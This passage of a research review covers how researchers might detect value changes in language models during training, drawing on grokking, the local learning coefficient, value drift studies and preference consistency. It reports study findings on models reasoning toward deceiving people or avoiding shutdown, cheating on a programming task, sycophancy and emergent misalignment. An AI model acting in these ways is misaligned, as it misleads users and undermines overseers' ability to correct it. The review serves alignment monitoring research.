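In one account of grokking, training gradually weakens the memorized solution until it becomes unstable and the general solution becomes stable, and the network then moves to the general one. This account predicts critical slowing down, meaning that the network recovers more slowly from small disturbances as grokking approaches. In a rival account, the memorized solution stays equally stable, and random differences between batches eventually push the network out of it, so recovery need not slow down.

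Xu draws on both accounts. The paper compares grokking to escape in a noisy system, but it also describes weight decay as driving the network through a bifurcation, where the stable states themselves change. The data, learning rate and weight decay usually stay fixed during a grokking run, so if stability is lost gradually, something inside the network must be changing slowly, such as the size of its weights.

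The grokking experiments in *Feature Lottery?* count against the simplest version of the noise account. They used the entire training set at every step, so there were no differences between batches, and the networks still grokked. The timing was also too regular for random jumps from an unchanging state, which should produce waiting times with a standard deviation about equal to their average. Across three runs at each of six levels of weight decay, the standard deviation was only 10% to 31% of the average. A steady push from weight decay explains this better, although three runs is a small sample.

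That doesn't establish the stability account. The instability that *Feature Lottery?* identifies at step 37 is in the attached clustering model, and the network's memorized solution might behave differently. Truong and colleagues consider their forecasting formula consistent with critical slowing down, but the formula implies that entropy falls faster as grokking approaches and doesn't measure recovery from a disturbance.

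A more direct test would apply pushes like Xu's to copies of successive checkpoints and measure how long each copy takes to recover. If recovery slowed well before grokking, the theory of tipping points would have some support in a trained network. If it didn't, researchers would have less reason to look for slower recovery before a change in values.

### What carries over to values

No measure like test accuracy marks when a change in values begins, so researchers would have to choose a criterion. Xu's results show how much that choice matters. In three Dyck runs at the same learning rate, the alarm fired at step 200. In Xu's data, the alarm comes an average of 800 steps before grokking if grokking means first reaching 95% accuracy, but about 4,700 steps before if it means holding 98% for three tests in a row. The alarms are the same in both cases. In another Dyck run, accuracy first passed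 98% at step 900 but did not hold there until step 11,900. A model's priorities could also shift back and forth before they settle.

The starting level is also harder to define in post-training. Xu compares the defect with its first three values in a network with random weights, and the three Dyck alarms at step 200 fired within those first three measurements. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and each new dataset or training stage could shift the starting level. Measuring the defect every 500 steps would add only about 4% to the computation if the batches were the usual size, since five pairs of batches require 20 forward and backward passes. But the largest network in these experiments had about 1.5 million weights, and Xu has not tested the defect on models with billions.

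A sign that precedes grokking on one task may not precede it on another. Xu also tracked how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. On Dyck and modular arithmetic, this share started to fall before grokking, but on SCAN it was still rising when the network grokked. Going from small networks to the values of a language model is a much larger jump than going from one of these tasks to another.

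The most specific measure best separated the network that failed to grok from those that succeeded. Networks that grok modular addition represent the numbers using sine and cosine waves, and Truong and colleagues scored how closely the activations matched those waves, on a scale from 0 to 1. In five runs the score rose from about 0.25 after memorization to about 0.62 at grokking. In the multilayer perceptron, which failed to grok, it stayed near 0.05 even though entropy had collapsed. Truong and colleagues knew to look for waves only because other researchers had already worked out how networks solve this task. To build a similar measure for goal consolidation, researchers would need a good idea of which goal might take over.

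## Measuring stages of development in small language models

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that aims to understand neural networks by tracking how their internal structures form during training. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organization, have worked on it since 2023. They hope to tell developers when and where to test a model and, in the best case, to let them stop a training run before misaligned values form.

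The programme concentrates on transitions, the points in training at which a network changes abruptly. Its founders argued that transitions occur, should be easy to detect, and may produce similar structures in different networks. They claim only that networks learn enough in transitions to make them worth finding, not that networks learn everything this way. A commenter on the founding post thought this undersold the idea, because transitions also matter for safety. Between transitions a model changes slowly, so developers who test it regularly can see how its behaviour is changing and have time to react. At a transition, its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what comes next.

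In modular addition, the measure that best identified networks about to grok required knowing which solution they would learn. The programme's main measure, the local learning coefficient, doesn't require this, which makes it attractive for studying values, since nobody knows which goal might become dominant.

### The local learning coefficient

A network's weights can usually change in many ways without affecting its predictions, and the coefficient measures how much of this freedom a checkpoint has. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the checkpoint's, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As the tolerance ε tightens, this volume shrinks roughly as:

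V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.)

Suppose a network has only two weights and its loss rises with the square of each. The acceptable settings form a disc with a radius of √ε, so their area is proportional to ε and λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. If the data constrained all *d* weights of such a network, λ would be *d*/2. Real networks have lower values, which means they can be compressed further than their number of weights suggests, according to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). A higher coefficient therefore indicates a more complex solution.

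Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions, so researchers use an estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

λ̂(w*) = nβ[E(ℓₙ(w)) − ℓₙ(w*)]

The checkpoint's weights are w*, and ℓₙ(w) is the average loss on n training examples when the weights are w. A sampling program wanders around w* by combining gradient steps with random noise, and E is the average over the settings it visits. It visits each setting with a probability proportional to:

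exp(−nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

β controls how strongly the program favours low loss, γ controls how close it stays to the checkpoint, and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint.

The calculation for a single direction shows why this works. If the loss rises as aw² along that direction and γ is negligible, the sampled values of w have a variance of 1/(2nβa). The average rise in loss is a times this variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 whatever the value of a. So the estimator counts the constrained directions without measuring how steep they are, whereas Xu's commutator defect depends on steepness.

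Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives the reason to expect sudden changes in the coefficient. It describes an ideal learner that assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates these probabilities as data arrives. After n examples, the most probable region is the one with the lowest value of approximately nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the loss there and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's first term is 100 lower but its second is 184 higher, so the simple solution is more probable. Above about 19,800 examples, the complex solution becomes more probable.

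Both solutions remain minima of the loss throughout, so neither has to lose stability before the switch, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect critical slowing down. The theory also describes a learner quite different from gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. The programme's founders conjecture that a switch of this kind underlies most abrupt changes in real training, but the supporting evidence so far comes mainly from very small models.

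### Ten stages in two small models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small networks. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, and the other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression, predicting an output after seeing several example pairs of inputs and outputs. They divided training into stages using plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling. Then they searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched each stage.

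| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of tokens and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads learned to look at the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
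| Language 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | The model learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many internal weights fell to zero |
| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | No significant change found |

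Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Elena Petrov" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Petrov" when "Elena" appears again.

The third and fourth regression stages are the most relevant to safety testing. The model kept improving on typical inputs while it got worse on unusual ones, so a test on typical inputs would have shown only progress. The coefficient fell markedly over the same period.

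Even so, the coefficient did not give early warning. Hoogland and colleagues located the plateaus after training by smoothing the whole curve, using measurements from both sides of each plateau. A live monitor might recognize a plateau soon after it began, but that wouldn't show how the model will change in the next stage. Barez and colleagues conclude the same about the wider literature, in which researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events but have not predicted a transition in advance.

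During the second language stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the model's activations. This happened at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads formed, and before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit. Someone monitoring the run live would have had to identify those heads without that knowledge.

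The match between stages and behaviour is also weaker evidence because the researchers identified the stages first and then looked for changes in behaviour within them. A model keeps learning throughout training, so anyone who searches a long interval with enough measures will probably find a change. Evidence that boundaries from the coefficient fit the changes better than randomly placed boundaries would be more convincing. The researchers did find similar stages in repeat runs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version, no longer has the word "drives" in its title and describes the evidence for a link as "suggestive" in its abstract.

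### Sharp changes under a smooth average

Developers usually watch the average loss, which falls smoothly for most of training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that the curve is smooth partly because it is an average. If a model learns a hundred skills suddenly but at different times, the average of their loss curves can still be smooth.

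The POLCA method tracks the loss on each example separately and divides each change in that loss among the directions in which the weights moved. The share for one direction is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. The method then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

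One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned those at different times, but it did not isolate carrying, the step in which 7 + 5 puts a 1 in the next column. At most 51% of the examples in any of those groups involved a carry, while POLCA found a group in which 97% did. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that corresponded to points of English grammar. When the model improved on the group of noun phrases that rename something, it tended to get worse on a group of similar phrases in lists.

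About 35% of the POLCA groups in the addition model had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 35% figure reflects when learning sped up but not how sharply, though some of the plotted curves do drop suddenly.

This suggests that a values monitor should keep the results for different kinds of conflict separate. A model's average honesty could look steady while its honesty about its own mistakes collapsed, if it became more honest elsewhere. But if sharp changes are this common, an alarm that responds to all of them will fire constantly in healthy runs. POLCA also can't raise an alarm during training in its present form, because it chooses its directions using checkpoints from the whole run. It needs closely spaced checkpoints,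 20 steps apart in the addition experiment, which would take a lot of resources for a large model.

### Disorder around a jump

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the closest parallel so far to instability before consolidation. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, repeating the run with five random starting points. At each checkpoint they generated a long sample of text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

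At first the model produced mostly single letters and fragments. The number of different incorrect words stayed roughly level for 200 steps, peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. Around the same time, the average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. For example, "y" was common early on, then "yo" appeared briefly, and then "you" replaced both. The loss curves showed nothing unusual.

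Hong and Hong also measured how evenly correct words were spaced. They divided the text into windows of 21 words and calculated D = σ²/μ, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the number of correct words per window. Random scatter would give D = 1, and lower values mean more even spacing. D returned briefly to about 1 between steps 230 and 250, then settled below 1. Hong and Hong compare this to a system crossing a barrier between two stable states, which has to become more disordered before it can settle again.

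They suggest that such disorder could predict a coming change, but they don't measure any lead time, which would depend on how the jump is dated. They mostly place the jump between steps 230 and 250, when errors also peak. Elsewhere they call step 250 the onset and step 350 the transition itself, which would put the peak 100 steps before the transition. An onset criterion fixed before the experiment would have settled whether the peak came before the jump.

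The peak could also come from the model writing longer strings. There are 26 possible one-letter strings but 17,576 possible three-letter ones, most of which aren't words. A model that starts writing longer strings will therefore make a greater variety of mistakes, even if nothing in it has become unstable. A values questionnaire with fixed answer options would avoid this problem, because the number of possible wrong answers would stay the same.

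### Whether values would form this way

In forum discussions of the programme, one critic argued that the behaviours that matter most for safety probably won't form in distinct transitions. A model may learn them across a large share of its weights, either gradually or in a huge number of tiny transitions that average out into something messier. The critic also had a simpler explanation for the language model's stages. Some skills need several components, and each is of little use without the others, so progress is slow at first and then fast. Another commenter argued that detecting and locating transitions would not help much with alignment unless researchers could also understand them.

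The programme's researchers replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large model goes through. They expected transitions of many sizes and thought the largest, such as the start of learning from context, would be easiest to find. Better tools could then reveal smaller ones. They acknowledged that this approach could fail if every transition relevant to alignment were too small to study at a reasonable cost.

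Kangaslahti and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their small models appeared to learn some skills in sharp steps, but the average didn't show those steps, much as the critic expected. Whether values develop the same way is still an open question, since all of these skills concern arithmetic, grammar or spelling. Honesty might depend on hundreds of separate habits that a model acquires at different times, in which case no single checkpoint would mark the beginning or end of its development.

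### Larger models and an agent with a goal

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested related measures on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints, as it learned to match brackets. For each of 144 components, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the component's weights, and how much the predictions changed when the component's output was removed. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51, largely because both followed a trend across the whole model. The study compared changes over the same interval, so it did not measure lead time. Pythia-1B also learned the skill gradually and only partly, as the critic would predict.

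Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with the usual estimator at this size. With standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its own size, enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the program close enough to the original weights to preserve those predictions, the estimate reflected the sampling assumptions and hardly depended on the model. Other groups have applied the coefficient and related methods to language models of up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model of 9 billion, so this problem affects how much their results can be trusted.

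The programme comes closer to studying values in its work on reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tries to remove biases from reward models using susceptibilities, which estimate how a model would respond to small changes in its training data. This could help developers correct a problem they have already identified, but the paper doesn't test whether susceptibilities can give early warning of one.

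The closest result to a change of goal comes from a much simpler system. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. A test with the cheese in the corner would barely have distinguished the last two policies, much as in Hubinger's example of the agent that ran right to reach a coin.

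At each change of policy, the coefficient rose sharply while regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own, fell, so the signal coincided with the change. The coefficient also may not rise during goal consolidation. The agent moved from simple policies to more complex ones, whereas Ngo expects a single general goal to replace many separate tendencies partly because it is simpler. If he is right, the coefficient might fall, as it did in the later regression stages, and an alarm set to detect rises would miss the consolidation.

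## How values and character traits change over ordinary training runs

A language model's values can change a great deal in a training run where nothing goes wrong, and a useful alarm would have to avoid flagging those changes. Two studies describe such changes in detail, one tracking the positions models take on political and moral questions during post-training, and the other tracking character traits inside a model from near the start of pretraining.

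### Scoring a model's stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which had only been through pretraining, and trained them further. They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question was whether to "close the gates and stop immigration".

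At each checkpoint, the model answers every question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer and assigns probabilities to three stances on the topic: support, neutrality and opposition. Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives three numbers that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and reported 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

They then calculate two measures for each stance, where v is its average probability:

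drift magnitude = v at the end of the stage − v at the start

drift time = steps until v comes close to its highest or lowest value ÷ total steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval. If the neutral stance rises from 0.30 to 0.70 over a 6,000-step stage and is close to 0.70 by step 600, its drift magnitude is 0.40 and its drift time is 0.1.

Neither measure shows how sudden a change was. A stance that climbs steadily until halfway through a stage has the same drift time as one that stays flat and then jumps at the halfway point. A stance that rises and then falls back has a drift magnitude near zero. Both measures also require data from the whole stage, so they can't be used to detect a change while the stage is still running.

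### Immigration through two stages of training

Bhatia and colleagues first fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. On immigration, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run lasted about 6,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 500. The change was therefore nearly complete by the first checkpoint, and it could have taken 500 steps or only 50.

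Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. The difference matches the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shift in stance was a side effect.

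The early jump may not have been much of a change in values, though. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, so the model may largely have learned to avoid the question. Some of the jump could also come from learning to answer questions, which base models have little practice doing.

The second stage was preference training, which Bhatia and colleagues ran with three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model on the preferences and then uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on each pair of answers directly. If a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, its loss is:

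−log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π(a) is the probability of answer a under the model in training, π₀(a) is its probability under the starting model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a gains probability relative to b. If both answers take the same stance on immigration, training on this pair puts little pressure on the model's own stance. The third method, SimPO, doesn't use the starting model, and it mostly stops changing the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

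Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs of answers in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, differed in style but hardly at all in stance. So they built their own dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supports a value and one that opposes it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table gives the drift magnitudes on immigration for the Llama model already trained on WildChat.

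| Preference data | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| UltraFeedback | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Supporting answers preferred | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Supporting answers preferred | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Supporting answers preferred | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
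| Opposing answers preferred | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Opposing answers preferred | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Opposing answers preferred | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on the popular datasets changes values very little. Their figures support this only in part. SimPO shifted values by 0.18, almost half the 0.38 shift from fine-tuning, and raised support on climate change by 0.27.

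When the preference data contained a clear contrast, DPO had by far the largest effect. The effect peaked after about four or five of the nine checkpoints, which was slower than in fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with its existing one. The immigration results fit this claim, but the abortion results do not, because the probability of opposition rose by 0.90.

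PPO hardly changed this model's values, and they attribute this to the penalty. But they report in their appendix that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 in a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. The appendix lists exactly the same drift magnitudes for a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the production models. The two groups scored similarly on safety tests, including how often they cheated on a programming task. The result surprised the team, who warned against assuming it holds for other model families. They compared only finished models, so values could still have changed and then changed back during the later training stages.

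### Character traits during pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for trait directions at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The four traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue stories. Each story began by describing a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't fit the description. The direction for evil is the average activation over the malicious continuations minus the average over the kind ones.

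They tested a direction by adding it to the model's activations, a technique called steering, while the model wrote about new situations. They measured how much more strongly the trait appeared. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

The directions first worked about 0.22% through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write well enough for the method to produce a direction, so the traits may have formed before they became measurable.

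Whether the trait directions formed suddenly depends on the measure. Steering towards evil reached full strength almost as soon as it was possible, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The directions themselves changed gradually, with most of the movement coming early. Their cosine similarity to the final directions started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

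A monitor that compared trait directions between checkpoints would therefore detect a lot of movement even in a healthy run. It would also have to use the same prompts at every checkpoint. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the direction for evil from one checkpoint using descriptions, dialogues and stories, the cosine similarities between the three directions were all below 0.5.

Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model, although later ones generally worked better. Post-training seems to have adjusted how strongly the model expresses these traits without building new directions for them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moral concepts, which it finds in all seven base models it examines. Early directions did not always work in Apertus 8B, a second model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues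 studied. Its directions for evil from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished version.

### Why suppression came with DPO

OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, probably because the example answers were polite. It did not reduce the effect of steering towards evil or sycophancy, but DPO did, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further.

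Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop to preference data that marks harmful answers as worse, though they didn't test this by changing the data. The explanation is plausible because fine-tuning only shows the model answers to imitate, while DPO also trains it against the rejected ones. If it is right, it would also help reconcile the two studies, because preference datasets may contrast harmful answers with harmless ones much more often than they contrast opposing views on immigration.

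The result shows how the model responds when its activations are steered, and it may behave differently without steering. The researchers also tested the model only at the end of each post-training stage, so the suppression could have built up throughout DPO or happened within a few steps.

### A baseline for each stage

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found another large shift from a planned change in the training data. They gave each model a conversation in which it had already made a moral judgement and a user then disagreed. They measured how much more often the model abandoned its judgement after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when its developers added instruction data towards the end of pretraining. A monitor that ignored the new data could easily misclassify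 this rise as value reorganization.

The same stage can also affect models differently. Apertus 8B showed no comparable rise until supervised fine-tuning, when its excess rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way readily at its first available checkpoint and showed no trend afterwards.

A single limit for all stages would therefore work badly. Suppose an alarm compares the start and end of each stage and fires if the probability of any stance on immigration has moved by more than 0.2. It would fire when the Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat but not when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, though neither run went wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would add false alarms for Alpaca and for all three preference methods on UltraFeedback.

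A better method would be to repeat a stage several times with the same data and settings, record how far each value moves at each step, and flag any later run that falls outside that range. This would be expensive for a large model, and smaller models might not be a reliable substitute. It would also miss a harmful change that the training recipe causes every time, because that change would be part of the baseline.

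The baseline should cover individual questions as well as average scores. Huang and Cai found that models with similar averages could give in on quite different questions, and that this pattern mostly formed during fine-tuning and DPO.

Some apparent jumps come from measurement errors. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked moral concepts across 37 checkpoints of a small OLMo-2 model. In an early version of the analysis, the results alternated between two levels, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps, because a random number generator had no fixed seed. After this was corrected, the spikes disappeared and the concepts developed gradually.

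### What the gaps between checkpoints could hide

A comparison of the start and end of training can miss a change that later reverses. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B Think, a version trained to reason at length. They used 76 scenarios that might prompt a model to deceive people, avoid being shut down or use similar means to reach a goal. The share of answers with reasoning toward such behavior rose from 25% after fine-tuning to 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end.

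The peak at step 200 may be noise. The share was 34% at step 175 and 38% at step 275, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. But the share stayed above 34% at ten consecutive checkpoints, so the broader rise is more credible.

| Training run | Gap between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning on WildChat | 500 steps |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, pretraining | 4 billion tokens early on, later up to 2.9 trillion |
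| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, post-training | One whole stage |
| Alparslan and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 25 steps early on, later up to 325 |

The 2.9 trillion tokens between the checkpoints at 3.0 and 5.9 trillion make up almost half of pretraining, or roughly 690,000 steps at about 4.2 million tokens per step. A lasting change in that gap would appear as a difference between the two checkpoints, but comparing them would not reveal how abrupt it was. A warning sign that appeared and disappeared within the gap would not show up in either checkpoint.

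Most shifts in these runs followed a new dataset or stage, and many of those with checkpoints close enough to show the path were gradual. These runs are weak evidence about long reinforcement learning, where Hubinger's and Ngo's arguments are most worrying. The PPO runs penalized movement away from the starting model. The OLMo-3 Think run rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and its last numbered checkpoint was step 1,375. Such tasks may seldom bring a model's tendencies into conflict, and a longer run on open-ended tasks could produce different results. To test this, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints from well after the start of a stage, when the data is no longer changing and a sudden shift would be harder to explain as an intended effect.

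## Inconsistent answers as a possible warning sign

A model's average stance can move a long way in a healthy training run, so researchers might look instead at how consistent its answers are. If two priorities are competing, the answers could start to conflict before the average has moved far. However, some kinds of inconsistency appear whenever a model's behaviour changes at all.

### Four measures

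The same checkpoint can give different answers to the same question because a program draws each token at random from the model's output probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.

| What varies | What the researcher does | Example of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeats one prompt many times | The model admits a mistake in 6 of 10 attempts |
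| Wording | Paraphrases the question | It admits the mistake in 9 of 10 attempts with one wording and 2 of 10 with another |
| Context or persona | Changes the situation, or the character the model plays | It admits the mistake to a colleague but not to a customer |
| The pair of options | Compares three or more options two at a time | It puts honesty before speed, speed before obedience, and obedience before honesty |

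Some variation across contexts is desirable, since a model playing a monk should answer differently from one playing a soldier. Variation across paraphrases of the same question is harder to justify, and a test that uses only one wording can't detect it. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that sampling several phrasings revealed inconsistencies in models' moral preferences that the usual single phrasing would have missed. The last row describes a cycle, which no fixed ranking of the three options can produce.

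### Consistency in finished models

The best-known study of cycles is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared ten times in each order.

The researchers then tried to explain the choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. In their version, the score of outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

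P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's score averages 1, y's averages 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores to some of the comparisons and tested how well those scores predicted the rest.

If all three preferences in a trio were coin flips, 25% of trios would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted scores predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, which averaged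 94.4% accuracy.

The formula can also detect inconsistency where there is no cycle. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4o chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but split evenly between tradition and stimulation. The paper calls this a cycle, but an even split isn't enough to make one. If the three values have equal variances, the first two figures imply that tradition should beat stimulation about 91% of the time, rather than 50%.

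*Utility Engineering* compares finished models, which is a serious limitation here because a small model is not an early checkpoint of a large one. The trend with capability therefore doesn't show how consistency changes within a training run. (The "10 checkpoints" mentioned in the paper are points in a long prompt.) The closest the paper comes to studying a training run is an experiment that fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the paper gives only the start and end points, so the model's choices could have become less consistent in between.

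A good fit also doesn't show that a model has one goal. The fit uses 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes. An agent with hundreds of unrelated preferences would fit well as long as it could rank them. The fit's accuracy might rise from one checkpoint to the next simply because the model understands the questions better.

### How much depends on the question

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic reran part of this experiment with a question that also stated what would happen to the people in the other option, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The critic concluded that scores that were coherent under one framing could still change greatly in size under another.

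The paper's first author replied that the new question described different states of the world, so the scores didn't have to match. In their own checks, the researchers had found high correlations when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But he agreed that the models had no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

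Other work raises similar doubts. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tested whether survey results about models' cultural values reflect the models or the survey's design, and found significant limitations in the survey approach. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers elicit the answers, and that the preferences models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the gap between two estimates would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. These judgments concern someone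 else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

A model's answer can also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often picks "A" whichever outcome is listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average the two orders, which gives 50%, and they support this by showing that averaging improves the fit. But averaging discards information that is useful for monitoring checkpoints. A model that always picks "A" chooses the same outcome each time a prompt is repeated and switches when the order is reversed, yet its average is the same 50% as that of a model that picks at random.

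### Inconsistency in emergently misaligned models

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) looked for inconsistency in models whose behaviour had changed broadly. They fine-tuned four models on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, and made a control version of each by fine-tuning it on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and as each one rated its agreement with 30 moral statements on a scale from 0 to 5. Each question was repeated ten times, giving 30,000 ratings per version.

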